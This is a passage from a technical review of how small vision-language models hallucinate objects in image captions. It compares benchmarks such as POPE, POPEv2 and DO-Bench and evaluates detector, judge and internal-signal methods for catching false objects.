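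GPT-4o also had no access to the images, only to the model's caption and a human one, so it couldn't tell a false object from a real one that the human writer had left out. That makes the 0% for prior bias in captions uninformative. One published example of object blindness is SmolVLM2's "A woman is sitting on a bench and talking to another woman", where the human caption was "Two women waiting at a bench next to a street". The model's caption mentions both women and the bench, and the shared word "bench" should have let it pass in the first place.

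The most striking result is that SmolVLM2 almost always agreed with false claims that something in an image was absent. Erol took 100 COCO images that both models had described correctly in the one-word test and asked each model whether it was true that its own earlier answer was "NOT shown in this image". The correct answer was always "no", but SmolVLM2 answered "yes" 100% of the time and Qwen 14%. On the VQAv2 images, the rates were 98% and 51%.

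A model that said "yes" to everything would produce the same 100%, and this test has no questions where "yes" is right. But the original SmolVLM-500M answered 85.9% of the POPE questions correctly in Huang and colleagues' test, where always saying "yes" would score 50%. If SmolVLM2 is similar, it can say "no" to a plain question, and the negative wording is the problem. Erol also thinks the model answers as if the "NOT" were missing, but notes that it may just be worse at following a complicated instruction. SmolVLM2 did well when asked to name something absent from the image, though any reply that didn't repeat its earlier answer counted as a success.

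The failure therefore makes "Is it true that there is no cat?" a bad question to ask a model of this size, but it doesn't show that SmolVLM2 fails to detect the objects or would leave them out of a caption.

Erol also suggests that a language model of only 135 million parameters may be overriding the visual evidence, but SmolVLM2-500M doesn't contain that language model. Erol lists its parts as a 400-million-parameter encoder and the 135-million-parameter SmolLM2. According to Hugging Face's model card for *SmolVLM2-500M-Video*, they are the 360-million-parameter SmolLM2 and the base version of the SigLIP encoder, which Marafioti and colleagues put at 93 million parameters. Both pairs add up to roughly 500 million, so the mistake is easy to miss, but the encoder is much smaller and the language model much larger than Erol assumes.

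### The encoder or the language model

To study how to divide parameters between the vision encoder and the language model, Marafioti and colleagues paired two SigLIP encoders, with 93 and 428 million parameters, with language models of three sizes. They report that the larger encoder made performance significantly worse with the smallest language model, which has 135 million parameters. With the 360-million-parameter language model, it improved performance by 11.6%, but they judged that the gain did not justify the extra parameters. They used the larger encoder only in the 2.2-billion-parameter SmolVLM.

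This suggests that a very small language model can't use everything a better encoder provides. However, the performance score averaged CIDEr with question-answering accuracy, so it doesn't show whether false objects became more or less common.

Two other studies changed the encoder and came closer to measuring hallucination. *Flash-VL 2B* (2025) reports scores on HallusionBench, a set of questions about illusions and other misleading images. The model scored 34.8 with the AIMv2 encoder, 38.3 with the large version of SigLIP2 and 39.8 with another SigLIP2 version at higher resolution. The large SigLIP2 beat AIMv2 while passing on fewer image vectors, 144 instead of 256, so the gain can't come from finer detail alone.

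*A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found no consistent benefit from higher resolution either. With a Qwen2.5 language model, one size of SigLIP2 scored 91.6 on POPE at 256 pixels and 90.0 at 384, although the COCO caption score rose from 74.2 to 82.3. With a Qwen3 language model, the POPE score fell from 91.6 at 384 pixels to 87.6 at 512. Patch size changed along with resolution in both cases. Still, the results are less clear-cut than those of Dai and colleagues' 2022 experiments, in which captions had fewer false objects when the patches were finer.

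A larger language model seems to help most when the wording of a question is misleading. *Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination Across 5 Modalities* (Cao and Peng, 2026) tested several model families on 1,000 questions about scans, heart traces and tissue samples. Overall accuracy rose from 64.2% for Qwen3-VL-4B to 72.9% for Qwen3-VL-8B, but almost none of the gain came from reading the images better.

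| Type of question | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.8% | 62.8% |
| Paired with the wrong type of image | 97.6% | 98.8% |
| Assumes something false | 74.8% | 92.0% |
| States a false finding outright | 19.6% | 38.0% |

The encoder also grows between these two models, from 300 to 400 million parameters. If better vision had caused the improvement, scores on the ordinary questions should have risen too, although those questions also require medical knowledge that both models may lack. In CDH-Bench, the encoder changes in the same way between the 4 and 8 billion parameter models, but the results are inconclusive. The combined score hardly moves at that step, while the multiple-choice score makes its largest gain.

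Enlarging the language model can also make results worse. *On the Limits of Scale* examines inverse scaling, in which a larger model does worse than a smaller one. In 271 of its 375 cases, the two models had encoders of the same size class, and in 46 of those the encoders were shared or identical in design. These cases show that inverse scaling can occur even when the encoder is unchanged, but not how often a larger language model hurts performance.

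Research on models of a few hundred million parameters still lacks a simple experiment that swaps one part at a time, as Marafioti and colleagues did, but reports CHAIR and coverage instead of an average score. Until someone runs it, the case for a balanced pair rests on general performance.

### Quantisation

People who run a 7-billion-parameter model on a laptop often use a quantised copy, in which each weight is stored in fewer bits. In Erol's tests, Qwen2.5-VL-7B needed about 16 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per weight and about 4.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. Rounding the weights changes the model's probabilities slightly, which could change a close choice between "mug" and "phone" in either direction.

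Erol tested the effect on 100 images that SmolVLM2 and the 4-bit Qwen had both got right, first as they were and then blurred.

| Model | Bits per weight | Clear images | Blurred images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 16 | 97% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4 | 100% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 16 | 81% | 77% |
| SmolVLM2-500M | 16 | 100% | 97% |

The two versions of the 7-billion-parameter model did equally well on the blurred images. Erol reads the 4-bit version's three-point drop as a sign that quantisation makes the model more sensitive to blur, but that version started at 100% only because Erol had picked images it got right. The 3-billion-parameter model's low scores have a similar problem, because Erol did not use its answers to choose the images. The test would also miss most hallucinated details, since a caption could be marked right for one shared word.

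Quantisation may not be worthwhile for the smallest models. Huang and colleagues converted the 256-million-parameter ArgusVLM from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers and found that it generated 6.4% fewer tokens per second on a data-centre graphics card. Converting numbers between the two formats took more time than the faster multiplications saved. The researchers didn't report whether the captions changed.

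## Checking a caption with questions, detectors and other models

People who run a small captioner often have only the image and the caption, because many programs don't show the probabilities the model gave each word. They can still question the model, run a separate object detector, or ask another model or a person to check the caption. Researchers use the same methods to compare captioners. The most common method is polling, which tests a model with yes-or-no questions.

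### Yes-or-no questions

Li and colleagues built POPE, the standard polling test, from 500 COCO images with more than three labelled objects each. They wrote six questions per image, half of them about absent objects, which are chosen differently in each of the test's three versions. For the invented kitchen photograph, a question in the random version might be about a surfboard, and one in the popular version about a car. The adversarial version uses absent objects that often appear with the ones present, so a question might be about an oven.

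Some early instruction-following models answered "yes" to almost every question. In 2023, LLaVA did so for 95% of the questions in the random version of POPE and got 54% right. MultiModal-GPT always answered "yes" and got exactly half right. This problem is hard to see in F1, the main score in POPE. A model that always answers "yes" has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, so its F1 is 67%, barely below LLaVA's 69%.

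The same bias weakens the argument that POPE is less sensitive to prompt wording than CHAIR. Li and colleagues tried four wordings of the question on LLaVA and found that F1 varied much less than CHAIR_i did across four captioning prompts. But a model that nearly always answers "yes" will have an F1 of about 67% however the question is worded.

Newer small models do much better, with accuracies of about 80–89% in the tests by Huang and colleagues. But a model's accuracy can differ widely between versions of the test, which a single score doesn't show. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-Spatial Agreement Verification for Mitigating Object Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Models*, report that, averaged over three image collections, LLaVA-1.5-7B got 90.3% of the random questions right, 84.8% of the popular ones and 79.9% of the adversarial ones.

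Scores can also depend on how a program reads the answers, according to *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (2026). Some programs search the reply for "yes" or "no", which fails if the model writes a sentence containing neither word. Others compare the probabilities of the two answers, so the result can depend on which tokens count as "yes".

### Covered objects and misleading prompts

A model can answer some POPE questions correctly by guessing from the surroundings. POPEv2, from *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination*, tests for this with 500 photographs from COCO's training set. The researchers covered one object in each photograph with a black patch, then asked models whether that object was in the original and whether it was in the covered version. They separately tested how often some of the models' captions named an object that wasn't in the image.

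| Model | Object visible: says "yes" | Object covered: says "no" | Captions with a false object |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 95.4% | 49.0% | 46.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 92.8% | 66.2% | 17.7% |
| InternVL2-4B | 89.4% | 64.4% | not given |
| InternVL2-8B | 84.8% | 64.2% | not given |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 88.4% | 94.2% | 18.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 96.2% | 77.8% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 94.6% | 64.2% | 15.4% |

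LLaVA-1.5-7B still answered "yes" for about half of the covered objects. The smallest Qwen2-VL did best, partly because it answers "no" more readily, but its overall accuracy was also higher than the largest model's, 91.3% to 79.4%. One weakness of the test is that a black patch can be a clue. If two people sit facing a black rectangle on a desk, a viewer could reasonably infer that it hides a laptop. A "yes" is still wrong if the model is supposed to report only what is visible, but it does not prove that the model ignored the image.

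Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DO-Bench*, tried to separate poor perception from the influence of the prompt. They generated 124 scenes, each with one object that is out of place and without one that would normally be there. In a kitchen, these might be a surfboard and a kettle. Each scene comes with ten questions:

- Four ask about the out-of-place object. One is neutral, and the others begin with a claim that the object is absent, introduced by "I suspect", "I believe" or "I am certain".
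- Four put increasing pressure on the model in the same way about the missing object.
- Two are neutral questions about the out-of-place object in cropped images, one showing the object with its immediate surroundings and the other showing it alone.

PerceptionAbility is the share of cropped objects that the model finds. PriorRobust starts at 100 and falls as the model makes more errors across the four levels of pressure.

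| Model | Accuracy | PerceptionAbility | PriorRobust |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-7B | 28.6% | 89.1 | 8.4 |
| InternVL2.5-2B | 47.6% | 89.1 | 36.7 |
| InternVL2.5-4B | 56.3% | 66.9 | 49.8 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 69.9% | 85.5 | 65.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 64.1% | 89.1 | 53.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 65.8% | 81.5 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 85.7% | 87.5 | 84.6 |

The correct answer is "yes" for six of the ten questions, so a model that always answered "yes" would get 60% right. Three of the small models in the table score lower. Qwen2.5-VL-3B finds cropped objects about as often as GPT-5.2, a large commercial model, and its lower accuracy comes mostly from the questions about the whole scene, especially those with misleading claims.

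PerceptionAbility covers only objects that are present, so a model that always answered "yes" would score 100, and InstructBLIP's 89.1 may be largely due to that habit. PriorRobust measures how easily a user's false claim misleads the model, and a plain request for a caption contains no such claim. It doesn't measure the associations between objects that a model learns in training. The scenes are synthetic, although Wang and colleagues found the same trends in a smaller test with 50 real photographs.

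### Why good answers do not guarantee a good caption

A polling test asks about objects the researcher chose, which may not be the ones the model would mention in a caption. The model might wrongly say "yes" when asked about an oven that it would never have mentioned, or its caption might include invented curtains that no question covers.

Li and colleagues checked whether the models' captions agree with their yes/no answers. InstructBLIP's captions mentioned none of the 1,303 objects it had answered "no" about, and MiniGPT-4's mentioned only 5 of 1,445. A "no" is therefore a good sign that the object won't appear in the caption, but this consistency doesn't show that the models are right. InstructBLIP also answered "yes" for all 664 objects that its captions mentioned, so the questions did not expose any objects it may have hallucinated.

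A model can answer questions about objects less accurately than another model but name false objects in fewer of its captions. Of the three models that Ren and colleagues tested, MiniGPT-4 had the lowest accuracy on adversarial questions, 64.8% compared with 79.9% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. But 32.0% of its captions named a false object, compared with 49.4% of LLaVA's, and a smaller share of its object mentions were false. Similarly, in the POPEv2 table, Qwen2-VL-2B was far better than the 72-billion-parameter version at noticing that an object was covered, but slightly more of its captions contained a false object.

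Improving a model's answers doesn't always improve its captions. *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* reports results on both answers and captions for LLaVA-1.5-7B with several methods meant to reduce hallucination, including VCD, which changes how the model chooses words, and HA-DPO and POVID, which train it to prefer better answers over worse ones.

| Version of LLaVA-1.5-7B | POPE F1 (adversarial) | Captions with a false object |
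|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 77.6% | 46.7% |
| VCD | 81.3% | 47.4% |
| HA-DPO | 82.1% | 39.9% |
| POVID | 82.8% | 48.1% |

POVID has the best polling score of the four but the worst captions. The differences in caption errors between POVID, VCD and the unmodified model are small enough to be chance, but there is no sign that POVID's five-point gain in F1 came with better captions. It is therefore safer to choose a captioner by testing its captions directly.

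### Checking one caption

A single caption can be checked without labels in four steps. They combine parts of several published methods, and nobody seems to have measured the accuracy of the whole sequence.

1. Extract the objects that the caption presents as visible.
2. Look for each one with an open-vocabulary detector, a model that takes an image and a phrase and returns boxes where the phrase might apply, each with a score.
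3. Ask the captioner about objects with weak scores, if it accepts questions. Remove those it says are absent.
4. Give the remaining doubtful objects to a stronger model or a person.

Suppose a model describes the kitchen: "A woman sits at a table with a laptop, a phone, a spoon and a red mug. A cat sleeps under the table, and there is a clock behind her. The room has a cosy atmosphere." The phone, the spoon and the mug's colour are wrong. The first step keeps the eight objects and drops "room" and "atmosphere" because a detector can't usefully put a box around them.

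For the second step, Ren and colleagues query the detector with four phrasings, such as "phone" and "a photo of phone", because the wording affects the score. They combine the results in two formulas:

$$S = \sqrt{S_{\text{average}} \times S_{\text{agreement}}} \qquad S_{\text{agreement}} = \rho \times u \times d$$

*S*_average is the mean of the best scores from the four phrasings. *ρ* is the share of phrasings whose best boxes fall in the same place, *u* is how closely those boxes overlap, and *d* is how clearly each outscores the second-best box, with 0.5 for a tie.

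Suppose the phone has an average score of 0.20. Two of the four boxes land on the mug, with an overlap of 0.7, and neither clearly beats the runner-up. The agreement is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.175, and the combined score is √(0.20 × 0.175) = 0.19. The table gives made-up results for the phone and four other objects, with anything below 0.40 marked as doubtful.

| Object | Average | Agreement | Combined | Captioner | Stronger model | Result |
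|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.66 | not asked | not asked | keep |
| Cat | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.27 | "yes" | "yes" | keep |
| Phone | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.19 | "yes" | "no" | remove |
| Clock | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.15 | "yes" | "yes" | keep |
| Spoon | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.04 | "no" | not asked | remove |

The cat ranks above the phone despite a lower average score, because all four phrasings locate it in the same place. With the detector alone, a cut-off of 0.20 would have removed the clock, which is small but is in the image. Enlarging the relevant part of the image for the questions helps, since most models in DO-Bench missed fewer objects in cropped images.

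The mug is still red in the corrected caption, because the detector only checked whether a mug was present. Checking colours, counts and positions requires further questions. "What colour is the mug?" is better than "Is the mug red?", because it doesn't suggest an answer.

### How accurate detectors and masks are

Ren and colleagues tested the detector step on 500 captions by LLaVA-1.5-7B. Of the 1,531 objects they could clearly match to a COCO category, 373 were false. A real object scored higher than a false one 84.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

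Removing the low-scoring objects cut the share of captions with a false object from 49.4% to 32.8%. Removing the same number of objects at random cut it only to 43.4%, so most of the improvement came from choosing the right objects. The agreement between boxes added little. Averaging the four phrasings alone lowered the share to 33.0%, though the full method left fewer false mentions.

The method also removed some real objects. It rejected 464 objects, and at least 91 of these would have been real even if it had caught every false one. It missed some false ones, since a third of the captions still contained one. Ren and colleagues also used the detector to adjust LLaVA's answers to POPE questions. Accuracy rose from 79.9% to 83.1% on adversarial questions but fell from 90.3% to 88.5% on random ones, probably because weak detector scores changed some correct "yes" answers to "no".

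Detectors are especially unreliable on small or partly hidden objects. If an image contains several chairs, the detector may pick a different one for each of the four phrasings, which lowers the agreement score even though all the chairs are real. A caption can also imply an object that isn't visible, as when LLaVA wrote that a baseball player was preparing to catch a ball in an image that showed no ball.

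Using more than one detector can help keep real objects in a caption. In *Generating Accurate and Detailed Captions for High-Resolution Images*, Lee, Seo and colleagues (2025) remove an object only if three different detectors all fail to find it. This should keep more small objects, but a false object also stays if any one detector wrongly detects it.

Running Ren and colleagues' detector on a consumer graphics card added 0.37 seconds per image to the 2.36 seconds that LLaVA took to write the caption, and took less than a gigabyte of memory.

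Another approach is to hide part of the image and see whether the model becomes less confident in a word. If "phone" stays just as probable when the supposed phone is covered, the word probably didn't come from that part of the image. In *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts*, Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026) covered the 30% of the image that the model attended to most and trained a small classifier on the change in probability. On its own, this was a weak test for hallucinated objects in captions.

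| Model | Masking alone (AUC) | With attention signals (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 72.8% | 87.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 66.1% | 82.6% |
| InternVL2.5-4B | 57.8% | 87.1% |

The AUC is again the chance of correctly ranking a real object against a false one. For InternVL2.5-4B, masking alone had an AUC of 57.8%. It classified 88.0% of objects correctly, but calling every object real would probably have scored about 87%, because most objects in captions are real.

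POPEv2 suggests one reason masking is a weak check. LLaVA-1.5-7B often still says "yes" after a patch hides a real object, so an unchanged answer doesn't show that the object was never there. Wen and colleagues' version also needs the model's attention and probabilities, which many programs don't provide. A user without them could cover the area the detector boxed and repeat the question, but would get only a "yes" or "no", not a change in probability.

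### Model and human judges

Asking a captioner to check its own caption is unreliable. InstructBLIP confirmed everything it had mentioned, and LLaVA-1.5-7B rejected only about 10% of the objects in its descriptions when Sun and colleagues asked about them. Removing every object that gets a "no" could also delete real ones, since Qwen2.5-VL-7B missed about 23% of the objects present in one POPE test.

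A stronger model helps most when its mistakes are different from the captioner's. Suppose a set of captions mentions 100 objects that are not in the images. A stronger model that misses 10% of them leaves 10 errors. If it has learned the same associations as the captioner, such as which objects usually appear in kitchens, and misses half, it leaves 50. Such overlap is likely, because many kinds of models are more prone to report an absent object when the objects that usually appear with it are present. A detector gives a more independent check, though it can also learn which objects appear together.

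Different scoring methods can also rank the same captioners differently. In *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency*, Leavitt, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had 14 models with about 1–4 billion parameters caption 4,870 images, then scored the captions in two ways. A program counted how many of each caption's main words also appeared in three reference captions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a commercial language model, split each caption into claims and compared them with the same references. The two rankings were almost unrelated. Qwen3.5-4B ranked last by word matching, with 31% of its words supported, and first by Claude's scoring, with 88% of its claims supported.

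Qwen3.5-4B's captions were about 5,200 characters long and included notes on how to write the description. Word matching counted words such as "identify" and "analysis" as unsupported content, while the judge, Claude, ignored them. The judge's ranking is more believable here, but Claude didn't see the images, so gaps or mistakes in the references could cause errors in its ranking.

Leavitt and colleagues compared 200 of the judge's evaluations with the images and found few problems. Checking a sample like this is a good use of human time when a test has too many captions for people to check them all. If a person finds that 10 of 200 randomly chosen verdicts are wrong, the estimated error rate is 5%, with a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. The check is worth repeating for each new task. In Ahmed and colleagues' study of blank and mismatched images, for example, people agreed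 with only about 60% of the judge's verdicts that a model had made something up.

A sighted person is often the best final judge of a single caption but isn't always available, so a blind user may have to send the image to an online model instead.

### Looking for omissions

None of these checks would reveal that the kitchen caption omits the refrigerator, because they start from the caption's contents. Finding omissions requires a list of what the caption should include.

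CAPability, a captioning benchmark, supplies a list of labelled items to check captions against. A language model receives the caption and one item at a time and decides whether the caption mentions that item. Leavitt and colleagues used CAPability to compare their models, trained on concise answers, with the wordier Qwen3.5. They measured accuracy by counting the captions in which the judge found at least 70% of the checkable claims supported.

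| Model | Listed objects mentioned | Captions that pass for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Concise model, 2 billion | 67.2% | 90.1% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 80.3% | 79.9% |
| Concise model, 4 billion | 73.8% | 96.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 80.5% | 93.2% |

At both sizes, Qwen3.5 mentioned more of the listed objects, but fewer of its captions passed the accuracy check. It would therefore rank higher if only object coverage were tested, and lower if only accuracy were.

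If an image has no labels, software has to list its objects. Li and colleagues used SEEM, a program that outlines and names the objects in an image, to write POPE questions without human labels. InstructBLIP's F1 on adversarial questions fell from 78.5% with human labels to 72.0% with SEEM's. They attribute the drop to SEEM's finer labels, though mistakes in those labels could also contribute.

Lee and colleagues instead start with the objects mentioned in the caption. GPT-4o suggests others that often appear with them, so "table" and "chair" might lead to "lamp", "books" and "cup". Three detectors then search the image for the suggested objects. If they find one, the captioner describes that part of the image, and GPT-4o adds the description to the caption. This can recover a refrigerator, but probably not a cat under the table, because nothing in the caption would lead GPT-4o to suggest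 one. Searching for a long fixed list of objects would avoid that problem but produce more false alarms. With 600 names and a 1% false-alarm rate for each, a detector would report about six absent objects per image.

To test the method, Lee and colleagues gave GPT-4o only the captions and had it answer POPE questions about 266 crowded, high-resolution photographs. GPT-4o confirmed 8.9% of the objects that were present when given InstructBLIP's original captions, and 13.4% when given the expanded ones. The scores imply that it also wrongly confirmed 11.0% of randomly chosen absent objects with the original captions and 10.7% with the expanded ones, so almost all of the gain came from adding objects rather than removing false ones. But the original captions are unlikely to have supported absent objects more often than present ones, so the labels or GPT-4o's answers may have been unreliable.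 This makes the test weak evidence for the method.

Adding missing details to a caption can also introduce errors. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, the original caption did not name the model of a blue race car. The expanded caption identified it as a Fiat Abarth 1300 GT, but it was a Fiat 124 Coupe. Any text added to fix an omission therefore needs the same checks as the rest of the caption.

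## Detecting errors from signals inside the model

A user who runs an open-weight captioner can record what the model computes as it writes, including the probability of each word, the attention weights and the vectors in every layer. The model computes these values anyway, so a detector that uses them needs little extra time or memory. However, the signals come from the same computation that led to the error. If blurred image vectors make the mug in the invented kitchen photograph resemble a phone, signals based on those vectors may also support "phone".

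### Signals available at each word

The simplest signals come from the model's output. Let *p*(*w*) be the probability of the word *w*, given the image and the words so far. Two common scores are the negative log likelihood (NLL) and the entropy *H*:

$$\text{NLL}(w) = -\log p(w) \qquad H = -\sum_{u} p(u)\,\log p(u)$$

NLL is high when the chosen word is improbable. For example, "phone" with a probability of 0.05 scores 3.0, and "laptop" at 0.5 scores 0.7. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many words, whichever one it outputs. Both scores can mislead. They can rise when the model splits its probability between "sofa" and "couch", even though the object is plainly there, and fall when a strong language prior makes a false word very probable.

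Attention signals measure how much a word draws on the image. Each decoder layer has several attention heads, each with its own weights. A method called SVAR adds up the attention from the word to all the image patches:

$$\text{SVAR}(w) = -\frac{1}{H}\sum_{l}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A^{(l,h)}(w,i)$$

*A* is the attention from the word to patch *i* in head *h* of layer *l*. *H* is now the number of heads, and *N* is the number of patches. By default, the first sum covers layers 5 to 18. Because of the minus sign, a high score indicates a likely hallucination. A related method, PAS, adds up the attention to the earlier words of the caption, on the reasoning that more attention to the text leaves less for the image.

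Similarity signals compare the word's internal vector *t* with the vector *I* of each patch. Contextual Lens (CL) uses the best match across all patches and layers:

$$\text{CL}(w) = 1-\max_{l,\,i}\frac{I_{li}\cdot t_l}{\lVert I_{li}\rVert\,\lVert t_l\rVert}$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two vectors. The score is high if no patch vector resembles the vector for "phone". GLSim averages the similarity over the few patches that best predict the word, then combines this average with the word's similarity to the last token of the prompt.

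Internal Confidence (IC) uses the patch vectors but not the word's vector. It runs the decoder's output layer on each patch vector, which gives a probability for every word in the vocabulary. The score is 1 minus the object's highest probability across all patches.

### AUROC and AUPRC

Using any of these scores means choosing a cut-off above which to distrust a word. Two measures summarise a detector's performance across all possible cut-offs.

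AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), also called AUC, is here the chance that a false object gets a higher score than a real one. AUPRC (area under the precision-recall curve) is roughly the share of warnings that are right, averaged over cut-offs that catch from a few to all of the false objects. Random guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the share of objects that are false, so an AUPRC of 40% is good if 10% of objects are false and poor if 35% are.

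Suppose a caption mentions ten objects, two of them false. A detector gives its highest score to a real object and its next two highest to the false ones. Each false object outranks seven of the eight real ones, so the AUROC is 88%. But precision is only 1/2 at the first false object and 2/3 at the second, and the AUPRC is the average of the two, about 58%. When errors are rare, a few false alarms hardly change AUROC but lower AUPRC a lot.

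### A baseline that uses only word position

In October 2026, Chen and colleagues at Princeton University compared seven detectors on captions of 5,000 COCO images. Six open models, each with at least 4 billion parameters, wrote the captions: LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.5-13B, InstructBLIP-7B, Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL2-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. The researchers used CHAIR to label each object as real or hallucinated and scored only its first mention.

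An added baseline ignores both the image and the word itself, and gives an object a higher score the later it appears in the caption.

| Method | Average AUROC | Average AUPRC | AUROC, LLaVA-1.5-13B | AUROC, Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0% | 21.4% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| NLL | 70.3% | 41.0% | 72.2% | 66.5% |
| Entropy | 71.9% | 42.2% | 73.6% | 68.5% |
| CL (similarity) | 73.2% | 43.4% | 82.3% | 67.4% |
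| IC (word predicted from patches) | 76.2% | 48.1% | 74.8% | 69.1% |
| GLSim (similarity) | 79.5% | 49.3% | 82.8% | 64.7% |
| PAS (attention to the caption) | 81.2% | 48.7% | 83.4% | 77.1% |
| SVAR (attention to the image) | 81.3% | 50.4% | 81.4% | 79.3% |
| **Position** | 79.7% | 45.5% | 83.2% | 73.9% |
| **Position divided by caption length** | 80.5% | 49.0% | 84.6% | 74.2% |

The baseline does well without using evidence about the particular object because later words are more often false. Only the two attention methods beat its average AUROC, and by less than two points. On both LLaVA models, position divided by caption length beat all seven detectors, but calculating it requires the complete caption.

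The results differ between models in ways the averages don't show. On Qwen3-VL, SVAR's AUPRC was 50.5%, against 37.2% for position. On Gemma-4, GLSim's was 40.5%, against 27.2% for position. Internal signals clearly improve on position in both models, but which signal helps depends on the model, since GLSim was the best method on Gemma-4 and the worst on Qwen3-VL.

Position also predicts errors less well on other images. On 5,000 photographs from Objects365, another labelled collection, its average AUROC was 66.0%, compared with 71.4% for GLSim, the best method there. All seven detectors did worse than on COCO, so their COCO scores are probably too high to expect on other images.

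### Removing and replacing earlier sentences

A detector can score as well as the baseline without depending on position. To test for this dependence, Chen and colleagues took objects mentioned in the fifth sentence of a caption or later and changed the text before them in two ways. First they removed all the earlier sentences, which moves the object closer to the start but also deletes information. Then they instead replaced the earlier sentences with generic ones of similar length, such as "The overall composition of the image is quite balanced," which deletes the information but barely changes the object's position.

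Suppose removing the sentences lowers an object's score by 1.00 and replacing them lowers it by 0.07. The lost information accounts for 0.07 of the fall and position for the other 0.93, or 93%. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, position accounted for about 20% of the fall in CL's scores, 67% for GLSim, 93% for SVAR and 98% for PAS. IC's scores did not change, because the image vectors come before the caption and don't depend on it. NLL and entropy did not fall either, and NLL rose, presumably because a word is harder to predict without the sentences before it.

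For the attention methods, the result follows partly from how the scores are calculated. PAS adds up attention to earlier caption words, so deleting those words lowers the score. SVAR changes too, because a shorter text draws less attention away from the image. Such a detector can still be useful, since objects mentioned late in a caption are more likely to be hallucinated. But it will struggle to distinguish a false phone from a real laptop in the same sentence, which someone correcting a caption needs to do.

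Qwen3-VL, InternVL2 and Gemma-4 showed less direct dependence on position, although the attention methods still tended to follow it.

### False objects early in a caption

A detector that depends on position should fail when the false objects come first. Chen and colleagues got the models to mention false objects first by asking them to begin with the "least obvious, smallest, or hardest-to-see elements" and describe the prominent objects afterwards. To keep the comparison fair, they scored objects that appeared in both the new and original captions.

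For LLaVA-1.5-13B, SVAR and PAS fell almost to chance, and position did no better than NLL or entropy. IC, CL and GLSim now performed better. The drop was smaller for the three newer models. These results matter for captions that put safety information first, because such captions also break the usual order of large objects before small ones.

Another test replaced the photograph with a blank grey image but kept the original caption and labels. A detector that uses the image should then do no better than guessing. NLL, entropy and IC fell to about that level, and CL and GLSim usually ended slightly above it. SVAR and PAS hardly changed on the LLaVA models and InstructBLIP, so they barely used the image on those models. SVAR did get worse on Qwen3-VL and Gemma-4, but it was less sensitive to the image on the newer Qwen3.5-9B than on Qwen3-VL.

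Chen and colleagues also used the grey image to sort the errors. If a model still predicted the same false object without the photograph, they counted the error as language-based. On these errors, for LLaVA-1.5-13B, all five methods that read internal vectors or attention beat NLL and entropy by 12 to 24 points of AUPRC. On the remaining errors, which depend on the image, that advantage disappeared, and NLL and entropy performed best for Qwen3-VL and InternVL2. We would expect this from the mug example. When the image vectors resemble a phone, comparing the word with those vectors won't expose the mistake, but the model may still have divided its probability among several words.

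### Combining signals

Detectors that fail on different errors can do better together. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a simple weighted sum of the scores, on captions of another 5,000 images. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, AUPRC rose as they added signals:

| Signals | AUPRC |
|---|---|
| Position | 51% |
| + SVAR and PAS | 53% |
| + CL and GLSim | 61% |
| + IC | 66% |
| + NLL and entropy | 71% |

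The two attention methods were among the best on their own but added almost nothing to position. NLL and entropy added five points even at the end, although they were the weakest on their own. For Qwen3-VL, InternVL2 and Gemma-4, however, attention added much more, and NLL and entropy added less.

HaloProbe, the detector that Zohrabi and colleagues built after finding that position distorts comparisons of attention, keeps the two kinds of evidence apart. One network takes 4,102 numbers, mostly statistics for each of LLaVA-1.5-7B's 1,024 attention heads. During its training, the researchers repeated examples of the rarer class so that real and false objects were equally common at any given position. Position alone then gives no advantage, and the network has to learn from the internal signals. A second, much smaller network uses only position and how often the caption repeats the object. If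 *f* and *g* are the two networks' probabilities that the object is real, the combined probability is

$$P(\text{real}) = \frac{f g}{f g + (1-f)(1-g)}$$

Suppose the internal signals give an object a low score, *f* = 0.3. Early in the caption, *g* might be 0.9, which makes the combined probability 0.79, so the detector accepts the object. Late in the caption, *g* might be 0.6, which makes the combined probability 0.39, so the detector flags the object.

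On LLaVA-1.5-7B, HaloProbe's AUROC was 93.5%. Zohrabi and colleagues did not test position by itself, but with only position, repetition and whether the mention was the first, AUROC was 81.7%. With only the internal signals, it was 92.1%. Attention therefore does carry information about individual objects when a detector uses each head separately instead of adding them all up.

Detection still depends partly on where an object appears in the caption. The first network's AUROC fell from 92.3% to 87.7% on a test set balanced by position. In a deliberately reversed test, with false objects taken from early in captions and real ones from late, the full detector was right only 62.3% of the time, compared with 52.7% for an ordinary network trained on the same signals. All the models in the study had 7 or 8 billion parameters.

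*MetaToken* (Fieback, Spiegelberg and Gottschalk, 2024) describes an older detector that combines several kinds of signal in one classifier, and tests it on four 7-billion-parameter models. The inputs include position, the number of times the caption mentions the object, attention from each head and several measures of probability. On COCO captions by LLaVA-1.5, the detector had an AUROC of 91.0% and an AUPRC of 72.6%, compared with 70.7% and 36.6% for the word's log probability alone. Its best results were an AUROC of 92.1% and an AUPRC of 84.0%, on MiniGPT-4's captions of street scenes.

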